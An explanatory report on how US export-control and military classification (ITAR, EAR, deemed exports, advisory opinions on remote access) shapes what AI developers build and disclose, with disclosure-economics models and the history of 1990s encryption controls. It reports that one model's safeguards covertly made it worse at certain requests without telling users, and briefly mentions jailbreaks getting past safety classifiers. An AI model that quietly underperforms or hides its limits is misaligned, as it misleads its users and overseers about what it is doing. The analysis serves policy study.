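# How export-control and military classification affects what AI companies build and disclose

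## What changes when a technology is classified as dual-use or military?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have reason to expect such controls on their products. They might respond by restricting, relabeling or hiding what their models can do. Whether they do depends first on what burdens a dual-use or military classification brings and which facts about a product lead to it.

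Officials use the word "classification" for two different acts. Export classification places an item on a control list, which determines whether its owner needs a licence to export it. Secrecy classification marks information as secret, so that only cleared people may see it. The owner of an export-controlled item can normally still sell it and talk about it at home. Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department office in charge of dual-use items), giving software to a fellow American inside the country is not an export. The two kinds of classification can overlap. The State Department's definition of controlled weapons data, in *Technical data* on the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), has separate entries for secret information, for inventions under a secrecy order, and for ordinary blueprints,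 plans and instructions, so a blueprint can fall under arms-export law without being marked secret.

### Two lists and who keeps them

The United States has two export-control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern the weapons, military services and related data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use and ordinary commercial items. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for encryption software. Items under BIS's jurisdiction that are not on the list are designated EAR99. That jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, but BIS requires a licence only when a further rule about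 the item, destination, buyer or use calls for one.

State decides first, because the EAR does not cover items that State alone controls. It decides with the agreement of the Department of Defense, under a clause of the ITAR that the legal-monitoring site Lexaris reproduces. The eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* sets out the tests. An item can become a "defense article" if it meets the description of an entry on the Munitions List, or if it performs as well as something on the list. State may also control an item that fits no entry if it gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage". Such an item goes into Category XXI of the list until State writes a proper entry for it. BIS also has a holding category, the ECCN series 0Y521, for items under temporary control. So even if a new product is on neither list, its maker cannot assume it will stay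 uncontrolled.

### One product under both systems

A forty-person company in Ohio might make a unit of electronics and software that lets a delivery drone navigate when satellite signals fail. Parcel carriers would want it, and so would any army whose opponent jams those signals.

The company checks the Munitions List first and turns to the Commerce list only if nothing there fits. If it is unsure, it can send the State Department a commodity jurisdiction request, under the procedure in the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the product's form, fit, function and performance, along with the history, specifications and brochures the company supplies. It must give a preliminary reply within 10 working days. If the company has no final answer after 45 days, it can ask State to expedite the request. It can also appeal the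 decision twice within the department.

If State disclaims jurisdiction over the unit, the company can ask BIS for a commodity classification determination, which provides the ECCN. Going to BIS first would be unwise, because BIS warns that nobody may rely on such a determination as proof that the item is subject to the EAR. A firm that skipped State could therefore hold an ECCN for something that State regards as a weapon.

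The milder outcome is that the unit is classified as a dual-use item with an ECCN. Whether a German parcel carrier can then buy it without a licence depends on the ECCN entry and the destination. A licence exception, a standing permission with conditions, may cover the sale. If a German manufacturer builds the unit into its own drone, it can generally sell the drone to most countries without regard to the EAR, provided that controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of the drone's value. The limit is 10 percent for the handful of countries under the tightest US restrictions. BIS withholds these allowances from some sensitive parts. For certain destinations, these parts include items in the "600 series", a group of ECCNs that BIS created in 2013 for military items moving over from the Munitions List.

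If State decides the unit is a defense article, the company must register with State even if it never exports one. Every export needs State's approval in advance unless an exemption applies. Sending a technician to show the German customer how to install the unit needs approval on the same terms, because the eCFR's *Defense service* includes training foreign persons and helping them to use a defense article, in the United States or abroad. The ITAR has no counterpart to the 25 percent allowance, since the unit remains a defense article after the German manufacturer has built it in. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, a guide for the university's researchers, says that the larger product therefore comes under the ITAR as well. The German firm would then need U.S. permission to sell its own drone to a customer in Brazil, because the drone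 contains the unit. State can also monitor how buyers use the goods, and it may revoke a licence without notice whenever it thinks this advisable.

The classification also affects who can work on the unit inside the Ohio building. Under both systems, releasing controlled know-how to a foreign national within the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Suppose one of the firm's engineers is on a work visa and grew up as a Chinese citizen before becoming a Canadian one. The EAR consider only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so letting her read the unit's source code, the program as programmers wrote it, is an export to Canada. Giving her the object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, is not a deemed export. The ITAR are stricter. As Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, they treat a release to her as an export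 to every country in which she holds or has ever held citizenship, including China. Because China is under a US arms embargo, the company would probably have to take her off the project.

The maximum fine is higher under the ITAR than under the EAR only for smaller transactions. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum administrative fine under the EAR as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Department of State (2025) set the main ITAR maximum at $1,271,078 or twice the value, whichever is greater. The 2025 figures still apply in 2026 because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, cancelled that year's increase on behalf of the White House budget office. For a mishandled sale of $50,000, the maximum is more than three times as high under the ITAR. For any sale above about $636,000, the two maximums are equal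 because twice the value exceeds both fixed sums. Violations of the EAR can also bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can bar a company from exporting. The added cost of military classification falls mainly on companies that follow the rules, because their foreign customers would rather not need US permission to sell their own aircraft.

### What attracts the label

A company can change some of the facts that trigger control. Many entries set a numerical threshold, and an engineer who knows the figure can aim just below it, a practice known as threshold design. For example, BIS's definition of "missiles" includes unmanned aircraft capable of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A cargo drone that can never lift more than 480 kilograms falls outside that definition, however far it flies.

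The United States sets some of these figures jointly with other countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states formed in 1996, agree by consensus on one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, and each member then writes the entries into its own law. This takes time, and the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) carries changes that members had agreed more than a year earlier. The European Union puts the agreed dual-use entries into a common list, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, but national authorities handle licensing and can also require a licence for certain unlisted items with a likely military use. China is not a member of Wassenaar. It has had an Export Control Law since December 2020 and a unified list of dual-use items since December 2024. Since 2020, its separate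 catalogue of restricted technologies has included algorithms that recommend content to users.

Entries without a number often use the phrase "specially designed", which BIS and State define in largely the same words. The ITAR version, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, excludes a component if its maker developed it for use in both listed and unlisted products, or as a general-purpose item with no particular product in mind. To use either exclusion, the maker must show this with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. A careful company will therefore write "parcel delivery" into its plans from the start, and it has a reason not to write down what else the unit might do. But "knowledge" under the rule includes the deliberate avoidance of facts, which limits how far the company can take this.

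The State Department does not treat a product's intended use, by itself, as a factor in deciding whether to control it, so a weapon sold to a civilian customer is still classified as a weapon. BIS does control some exports by use. Its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence even for an EAR99 item if the exporter knows that it is for a military-intelligence body in China, Russia or one of several other countries, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

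BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for specific exports when officials see an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users. It has a parallel power for ordinary military uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government does not publish these letters, has sent them fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with public rules. In June 2026, Commerce used such a letter to impose a licence requirement on two models from the AI developer Anthropic. A company can design a product to stay below a published threshold, but it cannot design around a letter, because the published lists don't show what the letter will cover. It can only influence what officials believe about the product, and some of what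 they believe will come from the company's own statements.

Under the EAR, most software and technical knowledge is no longer controlled once its owner makes it public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them, but they become subject to the EAR if a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. If two firms wrote the same navigation code and only one posted it publicly, the other firm's code would still be subject to the rules, even if that firm had held it back out of caution. Exceptions include encryption software, which stays controlled until its source code meets further conditions, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts.

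The ITAR's exemptions for public information and fundamental research are narrower than the EAR's. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, anyone free of contractual restrictions may publish EAR information, whereas ITAR information can become public only through channels listed in the regulation or with the State Department's explicit authorization. In NASA's *ITAR Definitions*, an old staff briefing, the fundamental research exemption covers work at accredited US institutions of higher learning, which leaves out corporate laboratories.

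Both systems, however, let a company describe in general terms what its product does. The State Department's definition of technical data excludes general system descriptions and basic marketing information on function or purpose, and the EAR exclude system descriptions that are not proprietary. The Ohio company may therefore advertise that its unit holds course under jamming, but officials may use the brochure as evidence when they decide whether the unit performs like a weapon. A developer that publishes test results for an AI model is probably in a similar position.

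### Which parts of an AI system the law can reach

Export controls can apply to several parts of an AI system. The chips are physical goods, and BIS already lists the advanced ones. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are a file that a developer can send abroad. An ECCN for certain weights, 4E091, has been in the regulations since January 2025, although the Trump administration has declined to enforce it. Knowledge of how to build and train a model can count as "technology", which the export-control statute defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The rule on deemed exports can then apply to a developer with foreign researchers on its staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) distinguishes all of these from the model itself, which it says Commerce had never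 treated as controlled technology before June 2026.

Remote access is the hardest case. Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. BIS addressed the same arrangement for ordinary software in three advisory opinions, long before today's chatbots.

BIS (2009) answered a company that asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS reasoned that the service is not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore need not ask about its customers' nationality, and it is not the exporter when a foreign customer takes its own results across a border. But if the provider sends the user controlled software, or manuals that are not public, that transfer is an export. A separate rule also still applies to anyone who knows that a service will directly assist work on missiles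 in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud company does not need deemed-export licences merely because its foreign administrators maintain servers on which customers keep controlled data. BIS placed responsibility for compliance mainly on the customer. *Cloud Computing US Export Controls* (2013), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, cautions that the opinion was limited to the facts of one request.

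The third comes closest to a hosted AI model. A company described an online store whose customers use a fully functional program in the cloud and never download it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data in return. This held even for foreign government users of encryption software who would have needed a licence to download it. BIS added that such a case might still involve an export of technology, but did not say when. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who wrote about the opinion when it came out, thought it completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad.

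On this reasoning, the EAR largely did not cover the two most common ways of offering an AI model. A developer could post the weights for anyone to download, relying on the exclusion for published software, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. The rules applied more clearly to transfers to specific recipients, such as sending unpublished weights to one foreign customer or explaining a training method to a foreign colleague.

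It is unclear how much protection the opinions gave. Each rested on the facts in one company's letter, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. All three also predate a December 2024 rule that gives a software key, meaning a code that lets a customer use a program, the same ECCN as the program. None addresses whether a password to a hosted model is such a key. Still, Mayer Brown found in June 2026 that companies across the industry relied on the opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. Congress was then considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The firm inferred from the bill that legislators thought BIS did not yet have that power, but Commerce assumed in its letter to Anthropic that it did.

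## Why would a company restrict, relabel or hide a capability?

Suppose an AI developer suspects that its new model can find flaws in other people's software and write working attacks on them. If officials suspect this too, they may require a licence for every foreign customer. The developer can make that less likely in several ways.

A company can make a model less dangerous by removing a harmful capability, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the model's training. It can instead limit the capability with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The capability then remains in the model weights, and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, may still give users access to it.

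Users cannot always see when a model's capability is limited. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay from June 2026, quotes the system card (the report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The card described safeguards that would quietly make the model worse at helping anyone build a competing frontier model, affecting an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic later changed Fable to openly pass such requests to another model. Anthropic said it aimed to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The limit, which was unrelated to export control, also hindered its competitors.

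In threshold design, a developer keeps most of a model's ability but stops just short of a published limit. Relabeling changes only the model's description, so a program that can attack networks is sold as a tool for defending them. The developer can also test the model and withhold the result, or skip the test so there is no result for anyone to demand. Skipping the test is worse for safety than withholding the result, because a developer that knows about a danger can still fix it.

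### Why silence ought to fail

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that withholding a result works, though it seems the easiest of these responses because it requires no change to the product.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, they know the seller has counted, and the seller cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude it is empty, so the seller does best by printing the true number.

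*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it, and suggests that such models could also describe a regulated firm facing its regulator. In a version that resembles a long technical report, the buyer can take in only a few of the many pieces of data. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

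For a developer worried about export controls, a high score on a hacking test is bad news. Imagine that every developer runs the same test, scored from 0 to 100, and that officials assume an average score for any model whose developer does not publish one. A developer whose model scored 10 will publish to avoid being assumed average. The remaining unreported models now have a higher average score, so officials raise their estimate, and a developer whose model scored 60 also gains by publishing. This continues until officials assume that any unreported model scored nearly 100. On this reasoning, no developer gains by keeping quiet, and the government does not need to force anyone to report.

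### Why it often works

The argument depends on officials knowing that the developer has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change their firm's future earnings. In the theory relevant here, which Smith explains in the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them.

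Smith illustrates disclosure with students whose grade averages lie evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If every student has an average and can prove it, only the very worst has nothing to gain from revealing it. Now let a share *p* of the students have no average to show. Everyone whose average is below some cut-off *T* stays silent, and employers value silence at exactly *T*. For these grades, Smith's general equation for the cut-off becomes

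*p*(3 − *T*) = (1 − *p*)(*T* − 2)² / 4.

If half the students have no average, *T* is about 2.83, and about 41 percent of those who have one hide it. If only a tenth have none, *T* falls to about 2.48, but 24 percent of those with an average still hide it. So even a little doubt about whether someone has information lets a good deal of bad news stay hidden.

Capability tests are closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's. A buyer of apples can safely assume that the seller has counted them, but an official who finds no hacking score in a system card often cannot tell whether the developer withheld the score or never ran the test. Grossman's condition that sellers tell the truth also offers less protection here, because an accurate low score can still mislead if the testers made little effort to bring out the ability.

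In Dye's model a manager is uninformed by chance, but a company can also choose not to find out. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can pay for a test and publicise the result only if it is good. If it must publish every result, the test is worth less to it, so fewer firms run one. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes firms share more of what they know but also leads them to learn less.

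A government could avoid the problem by making firms test as well as disclose, but it would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell cite US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. To write such a rule for AI models, a government would have to name the dangerous abilities before anyone had found them.

AI developers also have customers, who prefer models with high scores. Smith summarizes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes an outside party more likely to act against it. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. An AI developer in that position would publish enough to look competitive and leave out whatever might prompt the Commerce Department to act.

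### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A model will earn its developer 100 if it stays uncontrolled and 40 if the government controls it. The developer can publish everything, which brings a 0.5 chance of control and a benefit of 10 from customers who value openness. It can be vague, which lowers the chance of control to 0.3 but loses the benefit. Or it can hide results that it has a duty to report, which lowers the chance of control to 0.2 but carries a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 200.

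| Choice | Officials rely on the company | Officials test the model themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 + 10 = **80** | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 + 10 = **80** |
| Vagueness | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = **82** | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = **70** |
| Hiding | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = **68** | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = **50** |

When officials rely on the company for information, vagueness is slightly better for the company than full disclosure. It reduces the chance of control by 0.2, and the loss from control is 60, so the company avoids an expected loss of 12 and gives up the 10 that openness is worth. Full disclosure would be better if openness were worth more than 12 or the loss from control were less than 50. Hiding the capability is much worse than vagueness at these figures, and would be better only if the chance of the penalty fell below 3 percent.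 A company that chooses vagueness breaks no law and tells no lies, but officials learn less than they need.

The company may do even better by skipping the test. If officials treat an untested model like a vaguely described one, the company gets the same 82 and doesn't have to pay for the test.

When officials test the model themselves, the chance of control is 0.5 whatever the company publishes, because they will find out what the model can do anyway. Vague disclosure no longer lowers that chance, so the company has no reason to hide the capability from officials, and full disclosure is the best choice by 10.

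The public may still learn little. The company now gains only the benefit of 10 from publishing, so if publishing also taught competitors something that caused the company a loss of 15, the company would tell the government everything and the public nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators working inside a developer would announce that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but publish no findings. Developers might agree to this more readily, but outsiders could not judge the review, and the developer would face no public pressure to act on it.

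### When a dangerous reputation sells

The benefit of openness can be much larger than 10, because some customers want the most powerful product on the market and treat a government restriction as evidence that a product is powerful. Apple made use of this in 1999.

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* rates the 450 MHz version at 2,775 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the measure that export officials used. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), a rule from the office that later became BIS, set the threshold at 2,000 MTOPS. Above that, an exporter had to notify the government before selling to a civilian buyer in a "Tier 3" country, a group that included Russia, China, India and Israel. A sale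 to a military buyer there needed a licence. According to the Arms Control Association, desktops with Intel's Pentium III chip reached only about 1,300 MTOPS.

Apple's television advertisement for the G4 surrounded the computer with tanks. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* reproduces the narration, in which Apple told viewers that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time in history, and that Pentium PCs were "harmless". The weapon claim was false, because the G4 came under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items and was never on the Munitions List.

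The restriction did stop Apple from marketing the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000, according to an Associated Press report in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). For civilian buyers in Tier 3 this was probably a matter of paperwork, since the White House (2000) describes a 10-day period in which agencies told the exporter whether it had to apply for a licence. The restriction was also about to end when the G4 launched. President Clinton (1999) had announced looser rules two months earlier in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, and the threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000. TechJunkie notes that Apple advertised the restriction while its executives said they were fighting it.

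Apple lost far less from export control than the 50 in the worked example, so boasting was worthwhile. The calculation would come out differently if officials could take a company's product off the market altogether, as happened to Anthropic for a time in June 2026.

By then, Anthropic had been suspected for two months of doing what Apple did. In April 2026 it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". Stratechery sympathized with people who regard Anthropic's warnings as scare-mongering, and asked why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable, a version with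 safeguards, two months later. It still concluded that Anthropic believes its own warnings.

The announcement alone doesn't show whether the company was sincere, because a cynical company could have issued the same text. Holding back a finished model is better evidence, since the company gives up sales, although scarcity can also be good publicity. Capability reports are hard to interpret because developers have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, to impress customers, and a reason to understate it, to avoid export licence requirements. A single report may contain both exaggeration and understatement.

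### Other reasons for the same silence

A developer that publishes less after an export-control scare may have another reason for doing so. Companies withheld a lot of information before anyone proposed to control AI models. For example, Smith's lecture cites studies of firms that redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and attributes such withholding to the drawbacks of disclosure, such as helping competitors.

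Trade secrecy is the explanation that most resembles fear of government control, because a company with an advanced model has more to lose from both competitors and regulation. In Ding's model, which includes no export controls, a laboratory can publish proof of a dangerous capability while a competitor watches. Publishing helps defenders, but it also hints at the laboratory's progress, and the competitor may speed up its own research in response. Laboratories with a valuable lead are hurt most by this, so they publish less often. In a numerical example with invented inputs, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others.

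A confidential channel to the government would help to tell the two motives apart. A company that fears its competitors should be glad to report in private, but one that fears a licence requirement has most to hide from officials. When Ding adds such a channel to the illustration, 31 percent of the advanced laboratories report their findings, about a third of them in private. Public warnings also become slightly more common, at 21 percent, because the competitor now reacts to fewer of them. If real developers trusted officials to prevent leaks and still refused a confidential channel, trade secrecy would be a poor explanation for their silence.

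Developers may withhold details for safety, since attackers could follow published instructions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records support for sharing general findings widely and giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. A developer with this motive should still publish the main finding, whereas one that feared controls would want to suppress that finding first. Anthropic's April announcement fits the safety motive. As Ding describes it, the company released summaries of the model's test results and sent details of the unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, the usual way to privately warn those who can fix them.

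Participants in the same workshop suggested that companies would be more willing to report risks if they had legal protection for doing so. Their concern was liability, and a written finding that a model is dangerous could become evidence in a lawsuit. But fear of lawsuits should make a developer cautious about every kind of harm, including harm to its own users, which doesn't concern export-control officials. If a company began reporting less about hacking but as much as before about vulnerable users, liability would not explain the difference.

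Testing also costs money, and a small developer may run few tests because it cannot afford more. Cost is a weaker explanation when a large company drops an inexpensive test that it ran on its previous model, and it does not explain why a company would run the test but leave out the result.

Politics is harder to separate from export control, because the same administration may be behind both. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War earlier in 2026 over military uses of its models, and a company in such a dispute might say less in public whatever the export rules were. If politics were the reason, developers on good terms with the administration would keep publishing as before, and the others would become more open when the officials changed, even if the export rules stayed the same.

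Fear of export control should affect reporting more narrowly than any of these other motives. Companies would report less soon after a new control or a credible threat of one. The drop would mainly affect abilities that officials might control, and would occur mainly at companies with many foreign customers or employees. Internal messages that discussed a test result and a licence together would be stronger evidence of this motive than any such pattern.

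Published reports alone are poor evidence of the effect. In Ding's illustration, advanced laboratories account for 60 percent of public warnings both before and after the confidential channel opens, even though the channel changes who reports and how the competitor reacts. Ding therefore recommends that an oversight body hold compulsory, confidential logs of evaluations, so investigators can compare what companies found with what they chose to publish. A switch between compulsory and voluntary reporting would also be informative if it did not coincide with a technical advance. However, Ding warns that compulsory rules may change which tests companies run. A log cannot show what a test would have found if the developer never ran it.

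## What did encryption controls do to products and research?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the 1990s, American software companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, and at least one published its reasons. It is therefore easier to establish why they did this than why an AI developer's reports have become shorter.

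### Building to 40 bits

Encryption was on the Munitions List, and until 1983 every export of it needed an individual licence from the State Department. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, the controls served two purposes. They delayed the spread of encryption that US intelligence agencies could not read. They also let the government monitor and influence what companies built, because a company had to explain a product to officials before exporting it. Licensing therefore led companies to disclose a good deal about their products, but only to the government.

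Early on, the State Department let the Commerce Department handle encryption that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering, as well as banking products of any strength. The important change for ordinary software that kept messages confidential was a 1992 agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. A mass-market program could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with 40-bit keys. Such programs often encrypt these keys before sending them to each other, using a public key that anyone may know, and only the recipient has the private key needed to decrypt them. The agreement limited public keys to 512 bits and required that users be unable to alter the encryption. State checked compliance with a "vector test", in which it sent the company data and a key, and the company had to return the data correctly encrypted.

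State announced the conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment. Companies still knew the conditions and had a strong reason to meet them, because Commerce reviewed a product once and then let the company sell it abroad fairly freely, while State generally required individual licences. Many firms therefore made a second, 40-bit edition for foreign customers. Netscape offered Americans a 128-bit edition of Navigator, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, and everyone else a 40-bit one.

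A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try them all. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | At a million keys a second | At a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years | 7 months |
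| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 2004, one home computer could test about a million keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the American edition was about 3 × 10²⁶ times harder to break by this method than the foreign one. The 512-bit limit on public keys allowed less security than its size suggests, because an attacker can work out the private key for RSA, the most common kind of public key, by splitting a large number into its two prime factors instead of guessing. Researchers first did this for a 512-bit key in 1999.

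Netscape responded by restricting its product, and customers could tell from the edition's name. A later restriction was less obvious. Once the rules allowed strong encryption for financial transactions, Netscape and Microsoft included it in their export browsers but kept it locked. The browser switched to 128-bit encryption only when it reached a website with a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions could get. Foreign users had the strong encryption code on their computers and could use it with their bank, but not with most other sites.

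### Twenty-four bits for the government

By 1996 business customers no longer trusted 40-bit encryption, which was a serious problem for Lotus, an IBM subsidiary whose Notes program handled companies' email and documents. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), a summary of a newspaper report, quotes Notes developer Ray Ozzie as saying the company was "desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term solution.

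*Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996), a company backgrounder that a Notes engineer posted to a mailing list, describes the resulting design. Notes encrypted each document with a random 64-bit key. The International Edition then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attached them to the document. A thief who intercepted the document had to search all 2⁶⁴ keys. American officials could recover the 24 bits with their private key and search the remaining 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times less work. The recipient's copy of Notes recreated the attachment to check it, and refused to open the document if the attachment was missing or wrong. Users could get around this only by modifying the software at both ends.

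Notes was no weaker than a 40-bit product against the US government and much stronger against everyone else. Lotus also told its customers about the scheme. Kaufman (1999) noted that the company had issued a press release and that he had described the scheme in a talk, yet people kept finding the press release and presenting it as a secret, which once caused trouble for Lotus in the Swedish press. The backgrounder may not have helped, since it attributed the key only to "the U.S. government". A description of Notes that Cordian (1998) posted to the same mailing list named the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A foreign buyer who didn't follow American cryptography could easily have missed Lotus's disclosure.

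### Promises in exchange for 56 bits

*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), a November executive order, allowed non-military encryption to move to the Commerce list on special terms. Officials no longer had to consider whether foreign companies already sold a comparable product, and companies could not raise the question in court, because the President had determined that the answer might reveal secret information. The order also controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might convey to a reader. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) carried out the order. It kept encryption software under control even when its author had published it online, which would have freed most other programs.

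The same rule let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. To keep the permission, a company had to submit a business and marketing plan and meet its milestones every six months. Officials considered the scale of the company's research on key recovery and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. The rule therefore gave officials some say over what a company would develop next, whereas earlier rules had limited what it could ship.

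The policy did not last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration loosened the rules for 56-bit products in 1998 and retreated from key recovery. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed exports of products with any key length to companies and individuals, and of retail products to foreign governments. Exports to the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained prohibited. In October 2000, another Bureau rule removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

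The January rule let a company lengthen the encryption key in a product that officials had already reviewed if it sent a letter certifying that nothing else had changed. This provision would have been of little use unless companies could strengthen many products by changing only the key length. Much of the weakness in export editions was therefore probably due to a setting that companies could change as soon as the law allowed.

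The bureau still conducted a technical review of most commercial products before their first sale, but it described the review as a way to decide which rules applied, not to delay or deny sales. The government therefore gave up most of its power to weaken American products but continued to learn what they could do. Companies had much less reason to resent the review once they were unlikely to lose foreign customers by answering honestly.

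### A book and a lawsuit

Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in early 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Under the Commerce Department's 1996 rule, a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan.

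Zimmermann's company used the gap in 1997 by printing the source code of a new version of PGP. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program. Of the responses to the encryption rules, this was the closest to relabeling, since the program stayed the same and only its legal category changed. But nobody misdescribed what PGP could do, because its users wanted strong encryption and its makers had good reason to advertise it.

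As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program that he wanted to publish with a paper about it. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A federal district court ruled for him, and the government appealed. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* describes the court's 1997 decision as still the leading case on encryption and free speech.

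On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). The majority treated encryption source code as a way for scientists to express ideas. It held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs, because they required a licence before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought the basic function of source code is to control computers. President Clinton's order had rested on much the same view.

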